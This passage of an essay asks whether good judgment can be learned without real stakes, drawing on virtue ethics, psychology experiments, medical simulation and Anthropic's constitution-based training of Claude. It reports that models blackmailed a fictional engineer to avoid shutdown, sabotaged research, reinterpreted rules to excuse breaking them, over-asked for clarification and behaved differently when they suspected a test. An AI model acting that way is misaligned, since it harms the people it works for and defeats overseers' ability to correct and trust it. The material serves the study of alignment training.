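Stichter, who thinks that virtues are skills, grants that practical wisdom includes reflection on what a good life involves, which other skills lack. He doesn't think this refutes his view, because every kind of skill has features that others lack, and virtues are the skills that deal with morality. He concludes that a virtuous person acts skilfully, guided by practical wisdom, and that practical wisdom is not itself a single skill.

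Birondo thinks Stichter concedes too much, because doctors also have to reflect on their goals. If a patient who is suffering incurably asks them to turn off her life support, they have to decide what pursuing health means in her case. A later book, *Wisdom*, also argues that experts can and should deliberate about final ends. These replies show that the goals of a profession are less fixed than the rules of chess. But reflecting on the goals of medicine won't settle whether the doctor should stay with the daughter after her shift ends or go home to her own child.

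### Feedback on how to live

Stichter raises another objection to Swartwood, taken from the philosopher Daniel Jacobson. Skills improve through feedback, and feedback requires a target clear enough for the learner to tell whether she has hit it. "Act well, all things considered" is too vague for that. Swartwood mentions the objection in a note and thinks he can answer it. He also suggests that people get some feedback by reflecting on whether their decisions and principles fit together. This would catch inconsistencies, but it could miss cruel principles that are consistent with each other.

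*Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* questions whether moral life gives people the quick, clear and accurate feedback that skills require, even for particular virtues. Moral life may be more like picking stocks, where results are too noisy for experience to produce real experts. People may wait decades to learn whether a decision was right, or never learn. The feedback can also be wrong, as when police beat people for protesting against injustice. Some virtues are also hard to practise because the situations that call for them are undesirable. A person with the courage that soldiers need doesn't want to be in combat, so she shouldn't look for chances to practise it.

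Having something to lose doesn't solve these serious problems for the skill view. The protesters have a great deal at stake, but if they learned from the pain of the beating, they would learn to stay at home. They need an accurate judgment of what they did, which the beating doesn't give them.

Smaller skills are easier to learn. The doctor may never know whether she balanced honesty and comfort perfectly, but she can ask the daughter what she understood and find out within a minute whether the explanation was clear. A teacher can break much of good conduct into smaller skills like explaining clearly, though the overall judgment about what matters most is harder to break up.

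### Where the ends come from

If the skill view is right about these smaller tasks, learners can acquire the skilful part of wisdom without painful consequences. A painful mistake can make a learner pay attention, show her that something went wrong and give her a reason to do better, but a teacher can also point out the mistake, and interest in the work can keep her practising. A language model doesn't need a reason to practise, because its developers choose the tasks, set the standard and repeat the training.

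But practice doesn't explain why a human learner cares about the right things, and Swartwood assumes that she already does. He describes someone whose upbringing has taught her to care about honesty and justice, and who then learns through practice what those values require in particular situations. Someone who cares only about promoting himself could practise just as hard and develop similar abilities, but he would become clever rather than wise.

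People's goals can change as they practise. *Comments on Stichter's The Skillfulness of Virtue* points out that people often start with a vague aim and discover what they want by working towards it. The doctor might set out to upset fewer families, then realize that some of them need to hear upsetting news. But she would realize this only if she already cared about something besides keeping them calm.

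Feedback, like the regret that the Dreyfus brothers relied on, is only as good as the values of the society it comes from. Stichter cites the philosopher Nancy Snow, who describes how people in power held false beliefs about what was good for women and for enslaved African Americans, often to their own advantage. A slave owner could have practised what his neighbours called virtue for forty years and received only approval. More practice would not have shown him that their standards were wrong. He needed someone to give him a reason to doubt those standards, as the people he had enslaved could have done if he had been willing to listen.

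## Teaching judgment through reasons and examples

Besides giving a learner grounds to doubt her standards, reasons can help her apply a lesson to cases she has never practised. Suppose a consultant tells the junior doctor never to reassure a family after one good evening. A week later, a patient's son rings from Sydney to ask whether he should fly home now or wait until the weekend. His father has been stable for days, so the rule doesn't seem to apply, and she tells him there's no hurry. The consultant could have explained in a minute, without waiting for a patient to die, that relatives rely on what doctors tell them when they decide where to be. The junior doctor might then have realized that the son was asking much the same thing as the daughter in the corridor.

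Explanations often fail to change what people want, but they may work better on a language model, because training on an explanation changes the same parameters that determine the model's behavior. Anthropic has made the most developed attempt to test this. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who leads its work on Claude's character, says in *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* (Valentine, 2026) that developers should at least teach models to be good the way people teach each other, and that skipping this step "seems kind of crazy".

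### What Claude's constitution asks for

Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for Claude (21 January 2026) mainly for Claude to read. They use words like "virtue" and "wisdom" because they expect a model trained on human writing to reason with human concepts.

In Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues prefer judgment to rules, but they recognize that rules are predictable, make violations easy to spot, and are harder for a manipulative person to get around. Rules can also go badly wrong in situations nobody foresaw. Askell and colleagues therefore keep a few absolute prohibitions and try to explain them. For most other situations, they want Claude to understand the considerations well enough to write any sensible rule itself.

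They also worry that training on a narrow rule can teach a much broader lesson. If developers train Claude to recommend professional help whenever someone talks about their feelings, even when this isn't in the person's interest, Claude might generalize that it is the kind of entity that cares more about "covering myself" than about the person it is talking to. The doctor who fears a complaint might learn the same defensive habit from a bad night. If Askell and colleagues are right, a model could learn it from badly chosen examples, even with nothing at stake for itself.

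Anthropic compares Claude to senior professionals, whom people trust to use judgment based on experience instead of working through a checklist. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because senior professionals got that experience by doing the job for years, with clients or patients they could hurt. Claude gets an explanation of the relevant considerations, on top of an enormous amount of human writing. Those who think practical wisdom requires real stakes dispute whether that is a good enough substitute.

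Anthropic doesn't fully trust reasons and examples to produce the judgment it hopes for. In Claude's constitution, it asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight, even when Claude is confident that ethics requires doing so, because training is imperfect and could leave a model with harmful values or mistaken views.

### From a document to training data

Developers have to turn the constitution into a large number of examples before Claude can learn it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes two main ways Anthropic does this.

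One method is to have Claude write the kinds of documents that might appear in pretraining data, such as blog posts, podcast transcripts, academic papers and short stories. Some discuss the constitution, and others show an AI acting in line with it. A few are deliberately critical. A fresh copy of Claude revises each document, and the developers then train a model on the revised documents.

The other method is to give Claude the relevant part of the constitution and have it answer difficult questions. The developers then delete the constitution from the transcript and train a model on the remaining question and answer. The model learns to give the same kind of answer without seeing the constitution.

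### Refusing, and explaining the refusal

In 2025, Anthropic reported that models from several companies sometimes did terrible things in fictional scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues wanted to fix this. In one scenario, the model handles a company's email and has instructions to serve American interests. It reads that an employee called Kyle is about to wipe it, with his bosses' approval, and that he is having an affair, which it can use to blackmail him. In two others, it can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time across the three scenarios.

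The researchers concluded that Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, so it hadn't taught Claude how to behave when it could send emails and use other tools. In those situations, Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, which included a lot of science fiction about ruthless AIs. In the sabotage scenario, Claude misbehaved more often when the story gave the AI a different name.

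To reduce the misbehaviour, the researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI faced a similar temptation and didn't give in, and trained Claude to imitate them. The rate of misbehaviour fell only from 22% to 15%.

Next, the researchers generated new responses to the same sort of scenario with extra instructions. The most effective instructions were to think carefully about the role of AI, admit uncertainty, oppose deception, and argue openly against unjust rules while leaving the final decision to people. The researchers removed these instructions before training, after which misbehaviour fell to about 3%.

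Two of the transcripts show the difference. In one from the original set, an AI that inspects damaged fishing boats has the chance to sabotage a rival. It declines because sabotage would compromise its integrity, and returns to its inspections. In one from the new set, an AI could falsify performance data to survive an unfair comparison with another system. It works through its obligations, agrees that the comparison is unfair, and plans to say so through the proper channels. Both AIs do the right thing, but a learner can understand much more about why from the second transcript.

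Burnyeat called knowing which actions are right "the that" and knowing why they are right "the because". He thought explanations came last, once the learner already enjoyed acting well. Claude was trained on both together, which worked much better than training on examples of the right action alone.

### Advice about somebody else's dilemma

In each conversation in the most efficient training set, a user faces a dilemma and asks the AI for advice, but the AI itself faces no temptation. In one, the head of cybersecurity for a power grid wants to let automated defences act faster. The current rule requires human approval for any measure affecting more than 10% of the network, because an automated response once cut off 47,000 customers. But attackers have started to exploit the delay, and the user asks whether a threshold of 20% or 25% would be better.

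Claude declines to pick a number. It asks why the earlier response went wrong and whether anyone has fixed the cause. It suggests letting the system take small, reversible steps immediately while keeping human approval for the serious ones. It adds that the approval process might be made faster, and that a blackout on a mild spring night is very different from one during a heatwave. This is good advice, and most of it depends on noticing what matters in the particular case.

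The whole set contained about 3 million tokens, or pieces of text about the size of a word. Training on it reduced misbehaviour to about 1%. The researchers had reached the same level with scenarios that tempted the AI directly, but needed about 85 million tokens, 28 times as much text. The model trained on advice also did better on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour.

Its reasoning in the blackmail scenario changed too. Before the training, the model typically admitted that blackmail was an "ethical gray area" but went ahead because the stakes were high. Afterwards, in one response, it considered five options, rejected both blackmailing Kyle and spreading gossip about him, and accepted that the company had the right to shut it down.

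This is the strongest evidence so far that a learner can acquire good conduct without stakes. Nobody was harmed in these conversations, and Claude had nothing to lose even as a character, because the dilemma was always the user's. Claude didn't get feedback either, since each conversation ended with the advice and never showed its results. Stichter and Swartwood thought that learners could do without painful consequences but still needed to practise and see the results, whereas Claude improved by imitating good answers.

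Those answers had to be very good. To produce them, Claude drafted a question, revised it, and answered it under instructions to follow the constitution. A new copy of Claude then reread the exchange alongside the relevant section of the constitution and rewrote the answer. Skipping the revision of the questions raised misbehaviour only to 2%, which was within the margin of error, but skipping the final rewrite of the answers raised it to 19%, almost as high as before any of this training.

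Moving the dilemma from the AI to the user achieved very little by itself. Nearly all of the benefit depended on the last revision, and the model that did the revising was Claude Sonnet 4, the same model that had been blackmailing Kyle. Given time and the right text, it could tell a better answer from a worse one, but it couldn't yet be relied on to act on that judgment. Curzer thought that in people, regret gradually closes this gap between knowing and doing. Claude closed much of it, at least in these scenarios, by learning to imitate its own revised answers.

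### Stories, documents and cheese

In another set of experiments, training on more than 300 million tokens of the documents about the constitution, including some stories, also reduced the blackmail rate, from over 60% to 25%. A mixture that emphasized stories more reduced it from 65% to 19%. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Many of the stories described an AI having an ordinary but difficult conversation, and none were about blackmail. The narrator explained what the character was thinking and how it handled criticism or set boundaries. Aristotle gave music a similar role in moral education. Kutasov and colleagues don't know which part of the stories mattered, and suspect that any stories about kind and ethical AIs might have worked. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also reports experiments with stories about well-behaved AIs, and finds that documents about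 AI changed a model's behaviour more when developers added them later in training.

A model might learn to recite such documents without acting on them. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes this problem arising when researchers tried similar methods on Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions could list the traits the researchers wanted but didn't reliably show them in conversation, much like Aristotle's beginners, who can string together the phrases of a science before they understand it. Training on examples of good advice worked better. The model improved in situations quite unlike the examples, including one in which it played a therapist and another AI, playing a deluded client, pressed it to agree with the delusions.

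The clearest demonstration of what reasons add to examples comes from *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained two copies of a small model on documents explaining why it preferred some cheeses to others. One copy's documents said that the preferred cheeses were affordable, and the other's said that they were American. Both copies were then trained on the same conversations, in which an AI preferred cream cheese to Brie, for example. Afterward, the copy given the affordability explanation preferred cheaper options in art and transport, while the other took more pro-American positions on politics.

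People learning from examples face the same problem. A student who watches the consultant decline to reassure a family could conclude that doctors should protect themselves from complaints, or that the family needs to know what might happen. The example fits both lessons, and more examples of the same kind may not settle which is right, but the consultant can settle it by explaining why she declined.

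Li and colleagues also compared explanations with more detailed rules. They wrote three versions of a document containing the same five rules. The first had only the rules, the second also explained the values behind them, and the third instead added many subrules, making it as long as the second. Both longer versions reduced misbehaviour in scenarios like Kyle's, but explanations were better at stopping models from reinterpreting a rule to excuse breaking it. One model reinterpreted rules this way 20% of the time with the bare rules, 12% with the subrules and 2% with the explanations. The result supports Anthropic's preference for explanation, though detailed rules did better than Anthropic's philosophical argument might suggest.

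### What these experiments don't separate

The sets of 3 million and 85 million tokens differed in several ways, so comparing them can't show that Claude improved because it thought about other people's dilemmas or because it learned ethical reasons. In one set, an AI gave advice in a chat, and in the other, it acted with tools. The sets also covered different topics, and only the advice had gone through the final rewriting with the constitution in view.

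The drop from 15% to 3% is a fairer test of reasons, because both sets used the same kind of scenario and every response avoided the misdeed. But besides more explanation, the extra instructions included directions to be transparent and to leave final decisions to people. An AI that does both is unlikely to blackmail anyone, regardless of what it understands about ethics. To isolate the effect of reasons, researchers would need responses that express the same attitudes and take the same actions, some with good explanations and some with none.

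Pretraining is a bigger complication. Before Claude saw the constitution, it had learned from a vast amount of writing by people who had something to lose, including doctors and bereaved relatives. When Claude explains why a family needs to know that a night is uncertain, it may be using what those people learned from consequences that mattered to them.

A learner may not need stakes of its own, even if it depends on the experience of people who had them. The people born unable to feel pain learned a great deal about it from others, and Claude may have learned about grief in the same way. The experiments show that a short course of reasons and examples can bring out better conduct in a model that has already absorbed many people's accounts of their lives. They don't show that judgment could exist if nobody had ever had anything at stake. A model trained only on textbooks and code might get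 much less out of the same 3 million tokens, but nobody in these studies tried it.

### Is it only rule-following?

In the final rewriting step, Claude compares an answer with a section of an official document and changes the answer to fit. This is much like clerical work, and it seems an odd way to teach practical wisdom if, as Aristotle thought, such wisdom begins where rules no longer suffice.

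But most of the constitution gives Claude reasons rather than telling it what to do as a regulation would. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* (Mor, Abend and colleagues) describes the 84-page document as discussing with Claude the rationale behind the values Anthropic wants it to follow. It doesn't list the right threshold for a power grid. The trained model doesn't look anything up in the document anyway, because the text was deleted from its training examples.

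The more serious worry is who decides what counts as a better answer. If a passage in the constitution is mistaken, the rewriting step will produce answers with the same mistake, along with persuasive reasons for them. Askell and colleagues want Claude to understand their reasoning and ideally agree with it. But Claude's agreement would be weak evidence that the reasoning is right, because the training that taught Claude the reasons also made it more likely to endorse them. Children are in a similar position with their parents' values, but they grow up and meet people who disagree. Claude has at least read many people who disagree with Anthropic, and a reason is easier to challenge than a bare order. It is unclear how often a model would use that knowledge to correct its own training.

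### The nice teenager

Groff and Symons (2023) argue in *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* that a machine could never have full virtue, however good its training data. Aristotle distinguished full virtue from natural virtue. A person with natural virtue has good habits and wants to do the right thing. A person with full virtue also has practical wisdom, so she can work out what the right thing is when habit isn't enough. Groff and Symons are willing to suppose that a machine could reach natural virtue, which they call the morality of a nice teenager.

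Groff and Symons describe a woman who has promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day while he is away. She then gets the chance to hear a band she has wanted to see all her life, but she would have to stay overnight. A nice teenager might insist that a promise is a promise, while at least some wise adults would forgive her for going. Groff and Symons doubt that a machine could weigh these considerations against each other. If it learned respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another, it would need a third set to learn which mattered more, and perhaps a fourth to rank the others.

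A person would face the same regress if she learned each value separately and then needed a rule for combining them. People mostly learn from whole situations in which several things matter at once, and Claude's training examples also describe such situations. The answer about the power grid weighs the speed of an attack against the risk of a blackout and the need for someone to be accountable, without using a formula.

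Groff and Symons would reply that this is still generalization from examples, and that practical wisdom is by definition neither generalization nor rule-following. They hold that it is a power to judge particular cases that no description of regular patterns can capture. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) takes the related view that people can appreciate and respond to situations in ways that nobody can codify and machines cannot match. But people can't fully codify how to write a natural English sentence either, and language models learned to write such sentences from examples.

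If the claim is true by definition, it is also of little use for predicting how machines will behave. A machine could say the right thing to every family in the hospital and still lack practical wisdom in this sense. Groff and Symons make a more useful prediction, that machines will behave like adolescents, thinking in black and white and conforming to whatever is normal in their training data.

Researchers at Google DeepMind tried to train Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. Each of their examples was sensible, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when someone asked what 1+1 was. It had learned the response without learning when to use it. The researchers built a tool to find patterns that appeared too often across their examples, and they suspect that it helps to describe when a trait should give way to something else. Better examples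 may therefore partly correct the problem.

The results in *Teaching Claude Why* don't refute Groff and Symons, though. The scenarios measure whether a model resists an obvious wrong when it has a strong incentive to commit one, not whether it can see what a subtle situation calls for. A kind teenager already knows that she shouldn't blackmail Kyle. The junior doctor would never have blackmailed anyone either, but still failed to see what was called for. A better test would use situations that well-meaning people often misjudge, and have experienced doctors and the relatives assess the answers without knowing who wrote them.

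*Imagining and building wise machines* (2024) is more optimistic. It proposes training AI systems to monitor and manage their own thinking, which is close to the metacognition on Swartwood's list, and developing ways to measure this ability. If a model could learn to recognise that a cheerful conversation about soup might really be about whether to go home, it would have an ability that Groff and Symons expect only in adults. However, the paper sets out a research programme and doesn't show that anyone has succeeded.

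### Right feeling and a firm character

Constantinescu and Crisp (2022) raise a different objection in *Can Robotic AI Systems Be Virtuous and Why Does This Matter?* They conclude that AI systems can behave virtuously but can't genuinely be virtuous, because in the Aristotelian tradition a virtuous person performs the right actions with the right feelings and in the right way. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise emphasizes that Aristotle judged the disposition behind an action as well as the action itself. A writer in *Lawfare* argues that calling Claude a "good person" makes it easier to market and to trust, but distorts what it is as much as it clarifies it.

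Okamoto (2023) defends virtuous robots in *Clockwork Courage*, starting from the practical point that machines whose work affects people's well-being need an internal way to regulate their actions. That point holds even if the machines feel nothing, but it gives Constantinescu and Crisp no reason to change their minds about virtue, because they already accept that machines can behave well.

Training can't settle what a model feels, but part of Aristotle's account is easier to test. He said a virtuous person acts from a firm and unchanging character, and researchers can check how consistently a model behaves. The results so far are mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when a story gave it another name. Kutasov and colleagues also found that models trained on the constitution gave different answers when asked what Claude thought and what they themselves thought, and some of this difference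 remained in the later Claude Opus 4.5.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) put more pressure on a model's character by teaching a small model a constitution and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for breaking the rules. The model learned to break them, and its harmful answers usually followed an argument that the rules didn't cover the request. Giving reasons for the rules made little difference, although the reasons were peculiar. One version told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depended on the world's trust, which isn't most people's reason for not hurting others. The researchers also rewarded bad behaviour far more directly than a careful developer would.

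Shame probably helps some people resist when everyone around them rewards the wrong thing, and a defender of stakes could argue that this model had no shame to restrain it. But an employee who could lose her job for refusing to go along also has a strong reason to believe that the rules don't apply this time.

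## Can practice without real consequences teach good conduct?

People who read about an employee who went along with a cover-up often feel sure they would have refused, which is easy when their own jobs aren't at risk. If people can't tell from an imagined case what they would do in a real one, practising on imagined cases might teach them only what to say. The same worry applies to the dilemmas that Kutasov and colleagues used to train Claude, because they were all invented.

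### Paying to spare a stranger pain

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) compared what people say with what they do. Volunteers in Cambridge were given £20 each, and in each of 20 rounds they could spend up to £1 of it to weaken an electric shock to a person in another room. Paying the full £1 cancelled the shock, and paying nothing meant the strongest one. At the end, a random multiplier could turn whatever was left into as much as £200. The volunteers had met the other person and felt a mild shock themselves, and after each choice they watched the person's hand react on a screen. In fact, the other person was working with the researchers, and the videos were recordings of shocks given earlier.

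A second group read a short description of this situation and said they would keep £1.53 on average, while the people with real money kept £12.52. Only 7% of the readers said they would keep anything, but all 20 people in the real version kept some money. When the researchers described the experiment to 88 others, 74% predicted the opposite, that people would do less harm if the money and the shocks were real.

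Part of the gap may come from how the researchers posed the choice. They asked readers of the description whether they would spend the £20 to stop the shocks or keep it, and the results are consistent with two of the 26 readers keeping all of it and the rest keeping none. In the real version, participants made 20 smaller decisions. It is probably easier to hold back 60p twenty times than to take £20 all at once in exchange for someone's pain.

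The researchers then tried three more imaginary versions, each closer to the real experiment. The first gave people a longer description, and the second had them work through the 20 rounds on a computer. In the third, they also met the other person and felt the sample shock, but they only imagined the money and saw a blue screen instead of the video. People kept more money with each version, and in the last they kept almost exactly as much as the people with real money.

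The last version matters more for training than the gap itself, because people chose as they did when the consequences seemed real, even though nobody gained or suffered anything. People chose differently after the short description because it lacked detail. Only 15 people took part in the most realistic version, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference, but the averages were very close.

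If the result holds, a learner can meet a temptation in practice much as she would in life. The junior doctor would readily agree with a written warning about reassuring families too early. But if a colleague played the hopeful daughter at the end of a long shift, the doctor might tell her that her father was past the worst. She would then have a mistake to learn from without having misled a real family. However, FeldmanHall and colleagues studied how people choose and didn't test whether anyone behaved better afterwards.

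### Shocking mice, and then people

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, 2018) describes a similar comparison at Ghent University. 192 students each stood in front of two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. An experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse instead. No shock followed either choice. Of these students, 16% did not press the button. Another 83 students only read about the situation, and 34% of them said they would not press it.

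So people don't always behave worse than they say they would. In Cambridge, the real situation made them more selfish, but in Ghent, where they had nothing to gain, it made them readier to do something unpleasant to reduce the total harm. Bostyn suggests in the Association for Psychological Science's *People Make Different Moral Choices in Imagined Versus Real-Life Situations* that people answering an imaginary question are free to pick whatever is most socially acceptable. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, which compares versions of a dilemma set in a game show, offers another explanation, that being in a situation may put people in a "hot" emotional state whose effects they predict badly while calm.

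A week or two before they saw the mice, the students had also answered ten imaginary dilemmas about harming one person to save several. Their answers didn't predict whether they would press the button, but did predict how quickly they pressed it, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. But after other psychologists reanalysed the data, Bostyn (2019) conceded that the experiment had too few participants to show that such answers predict imagined choices better than real ones.

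A larger experiment has since found more of a connection. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, 794 people had to decide whether a painful electric shock would go to two people or to a third person instead, and this time the shocks were real. Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality* that to choose the third person, participants had to walk up, look that person in the eyes and press a button on that person's shoulder. Answers to imaginary dilemmas predicted these choices moderately well according to the paper, though Bostyn's essay calls the connection "only very modest".

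The participants then watched the shocks and had to choose again. About a third of them switched, mostly to share out the pain more fairly. Seeing the harm they had caused may have taught them something, as a defender of stakes might say, but the situation had also changed, because some of the people in the chairs had already suffered and others hadn't. The usual imaginary dilemma leaves out what happened before, so nobody can practise this kind of judgment on it. Trainers can fix this by writing cases that include that history. They could easily describe a family whom another doctor had already misled, and ask what to tell them now.

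### Practising on mannequins

Medicine has the most experience of training people where mistakes hurt nobody. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) combined 609 studies of more than 35,000 trainees who had practised on simulators such as mannequins, plastic models and virtual-reality machines. It reported the benefits in standard deviations, a measure of how much people differ from one another. A benefit of 1 means the average person with the training does better than about 84% of people without it.

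| What the researchers measured | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| Skill in a test setting | about 1.1 |
| Behaviour with real patients | about 0.8 |
| Effects on the patients themselves | 0.5 |

In the randomized trials alone, the benefit to patients was 0.37.

The benefit is smaller when it is measured further from the simulator. The tests of skill usually took place on the same machine as the training, so some of the gain may be familiarity with the machine. But the trainees evidently learned something that helped them treat patients. The smaller benefit for patients doesn't show that trainees learned less because nothing was at stake, since complications and survival also depend on the illness, the other staff and luck.

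These studies compared simulation with no training, and two-thirds of them did so only by testing the same people before and after. They therefore can't show whether an hour with a mannequin teaches more or less than an hour with a patient. Courses that gave trainees a lot of feedback often showed smaller benefits than courses that gave little. This is surprising on the skill view, because Ericsson and colleagues thought that people hardly improve without adequate feedback. Cook and colleagues had also expected the opposite, and they warn that other differences between the courses could explain the result. A more recent review, *Progress in educational theory and translational implementation of simulation-based education*, finds that the evidence about deaths and serious complications is still weak and comes mostly from small studies at single hospitals.

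### Practising difficult conversations

Cook and colleagues left out training with actors who play patients, and most of the studies they combined were about procedures such as keyhole surgery and resuscitation. Conversations demand more of the judgment that the junior doctor lacked, and the results of training for them are less impressive. *Psychosocial Care for Adult Cancer Patients* summarizes a review of 17 randomized trials of communication training in cancer care. Trained staff asked more open questions and showed more empathy, but only by about 0.25 standard deviations for questions and 0.18 for empathy, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted.

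It is also unclear whether patients end up better off. *Oncology Communication Skills Training* describes a study in which trained cancer doctors gave more emotional support and explained things better in simulated consultations. Their real patients were also less depressed than the patients of doctors without the training.

Another trial found nearly the opposite. In the interview *Medical Residents and Nurse Practitioners*, Dr. Curtis describes a trial that used simulations to teach junior doctors and trainee nurse practitioners how to talk about the end of life. Their skills improved. Patients overall didn't rate their communication any higher, although the sickest patients did. To the researchers' surprise, the trained group's patients also had slightly more symptoms of depression, especially if their doctor was in the first year of residency.

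One explanation is that beginners used their new techniques clumsily, for example by raising death with someone who wasn't ready to discuss it. This would fit the results for first-year doctors, and would mean they had learned what to say but not when to say it. But some patients may have been sadder because they now understood how ill they were. The daughter in the corridor would have had a worse evening if the doctor had told her that the night was uncertain, but the doctor would still have been right to tell her. Depression scores could rise after either a tactless conversation or an honest one, so even real consequences may be poor feedback unless someone interprets them.

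Simulation removes the danger to patients, but not everything the trainee cares about. A doctor rehearsing with an actor usually wants to be good at her job, and she may be embarrassed if she does badly in front of colleagues. So these studies are decent evidence that people can improve without putting anyone at risk, but much weaker evidence that a learner that cares about nothing could improve the same way.

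### Students who read about meat

Studying an argument is further from real life than rehearsing with an actor. In *Do Ethics Classes Influence Student Behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer tested whether it changes behavior, using 1,332 students in four large philosophy classes. Some students read an article on the ethics of eating meat, and the others read one on giving to charity. Both groups had the option of watching a related video, and then discussed their topic with a teaching assistant for 50 minutes.

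The researchers used campus food receipts from 495 of the students rather than relying on what they said about their diets. They looked at purchases of at least $4.99, roughly the price of a meal. Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among those who had studied charity.

The three philosophers later ran a similar study with three more classes. Meat fell from 30% to 23% of all purchases among the students who took part, and stayed the same among students who didn't. Half the students in these classes had also watched a film with footage from factory farms. They were no more likely than the others to say afterwards that eating factory-farmed meat was wrong, but they may have cut down on it more. The researchers had receipts for only 113 of the students, so they couldn't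 be sure. If the film did have this effect, it changed what students did more than what they said, as Curzer or the Dreyfus brothers might expect of something that works through feeling. But the suffering on the screen was not the students' own, and they hadn't just made a mistake that had consequences for themselves.

These changes are small, and the receipts don't show whether they lasted for years. Still, the students learned something in a classroom and acted on it at the till, even though that meant giving up food they liked.

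### Professors who teach ethics

An hour of ethics may change what students eat, but a career in ethics does not seem to make people behave unusually well. For *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors* (2014), Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust surveyed 198 ethics professors, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments about such things as voting, giving to charity, answering students' emails and keeping in touch with their mothers. For some of these, they could also check what people had actually done. They found no issue on which the ethicists behaved clearly better than both of the other groups.

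The comparison with the students is especially interesting on meat. Among the ethicists, 60% said that regularly eating the meat of mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of the other philosophers and 19% of the other professors. But 37% of the ethicists had eaten it at their last evening meal, a share not detectably different from those of the other groups.

The two findings can both be true. Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer measured a change by comparing students with similar students who had studied something else. Schwitzgebel and Rust compared people who had chosen different careers, and nobody knows how the ethicists would have behaved in another field. The survey could also have missed an effect as small as the one in the classroom, because a difference of seven percentage points is hard to detect in groups of about 200 people who each report on one dinner.

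The content of the teaching also differed. The students were given one argument about something they did nearly every day, and the researchers looked at that same behaviour soon afterwards. An ethics professor spends years on arguments for and against many different conclusions, many of which have nothing to do with her own life. She has probably read a dozen replies to the case against eating meat, so she is well placed to find one that justifies eating it.

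A short, focused lesson can therefore change a particular habit, even if a lifetime of study doesn't make people better in general. Practical wisdom covers the whole of life, so the evidence from the professors is probably more relevant to whether study can produce it. Claude's training on ethical advice looks more like the students' class, since the researchers tested Claude soon afterwards on a few kinds of misconduct.

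### A questionnaire on virtue

Language models talk about ethics at least as fluently as professors do. In *Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas*, Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos (2026) gave nine families of models seven everyday dilemmas. In one, a colleague asks you not to mention his mistake in a spreadsheet behind a report that management has already praised. The model ranks five responses by how ethically preferable they are. The responses range from reporting the mistake at once to leaving it alone.

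To score the rankings, the researchers proposed an order for each of five virtues, from the response that expresses the virtue most to the one that expresses it least. They kept an order only if more than 100 people had considered it and at least 95% agreed. A model scores 100 for matching the order exactly and 0 for reversing it. Swapping two neighbouring responses lowers the score by five points, and a random ranking would score 50 on average. The models' highest average was 90.4, for practical wisdom, and their lowest was 76.9, for temperance.

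This shows that the models prefer the responses that people consider practically wise more than a random ranking would. But practical wisdom may have come first partly because asking which response is best overall is very close to asking which is practically wise, whereas the most courageous response may not be the best. The people who checked the orders also saw the researchers' proposal first, and Tzachristas and Pavlopoulos admit that this may have made the checkers more likely to agree. They add that the scores don't show that models literally have virtues.

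The scores are even weaker evidence about conduct. The model is told that it is taking part in a survey on ethical decisions, and it is given the relevant facts and a list of options. The junior doctor could have ranked five replies to the daughter well, but she had trouble because nobody told her she was facing a dilemma. Similarly, Claude Sonnet 4 could improve an answer about ethics while still being willing to blackmail Kyle. Like the Cambridge volunteers who read the short description, a model that fills in a questionnaire is asked what it would do in a situation with most of the pressure removed.

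A more realistic test would give the model some other task, tools and a reason to misbehave, without mentioning ethics. Developers already run tests like this, but the tests work only if the model responds to the invented situation as it would to a real one.

### When the learner suspects a test

Some recent language models write during such a test that they suspect the situation is invented and that someone is checking how they behave. Good behaviour in the test is then weaker evidence of what the model would do in a real job.

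People in experiments also doubt that the set-up is real. The students in front of the mice put the chance that no shock would come at 55% on average, though most still felt very uncomfortable. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up, since someone who thinks the shocks are fake can keep the money with a clear conscience. Researchers can't do the same with a model if nearly every case involves doubt, because they would have almost no results left.

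In ordinary simulation, knowing that the situation isn't real doesn't hinder the learner. A junior doctor practising a conversation with a patient's family, for example, knows that a colleague from radiology is playing the relative. The exercise works because the doctor wants to do better with real families and tries to use what she has learned when she meets one.

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever produced the high-scoring answers, whether or not the model has any such intention. Suppose a model has learned to recognize invented cases by small signs, such as a temptation that turns up too conveniently. It could then learn to be honest with families in general, or just to be honest with them whenever the case looks invented. If every training case looks invented, both lessons produce the same answers and get the same scores. A model that had learned the second might do perfectly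 in every exercise and then mislead a real family.

A model that identifies a situation as a possible test may still have learned good conduct. It may behave the same way whether or not the situation seems real, like a conscientious doctor who speaks to families in the same way whether or not the consultant is listening. But good results can't show this if every situation seemed equally likely to be a test. Researchers would have to change how real the situation seems, keep everything else the same and see whether the behaviour changes.

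After training on thousands of conversations with invented daughters, a model might also mistake a real daughter for part of another exercise, and answer her with whatever it thinks an examiner would like to see.

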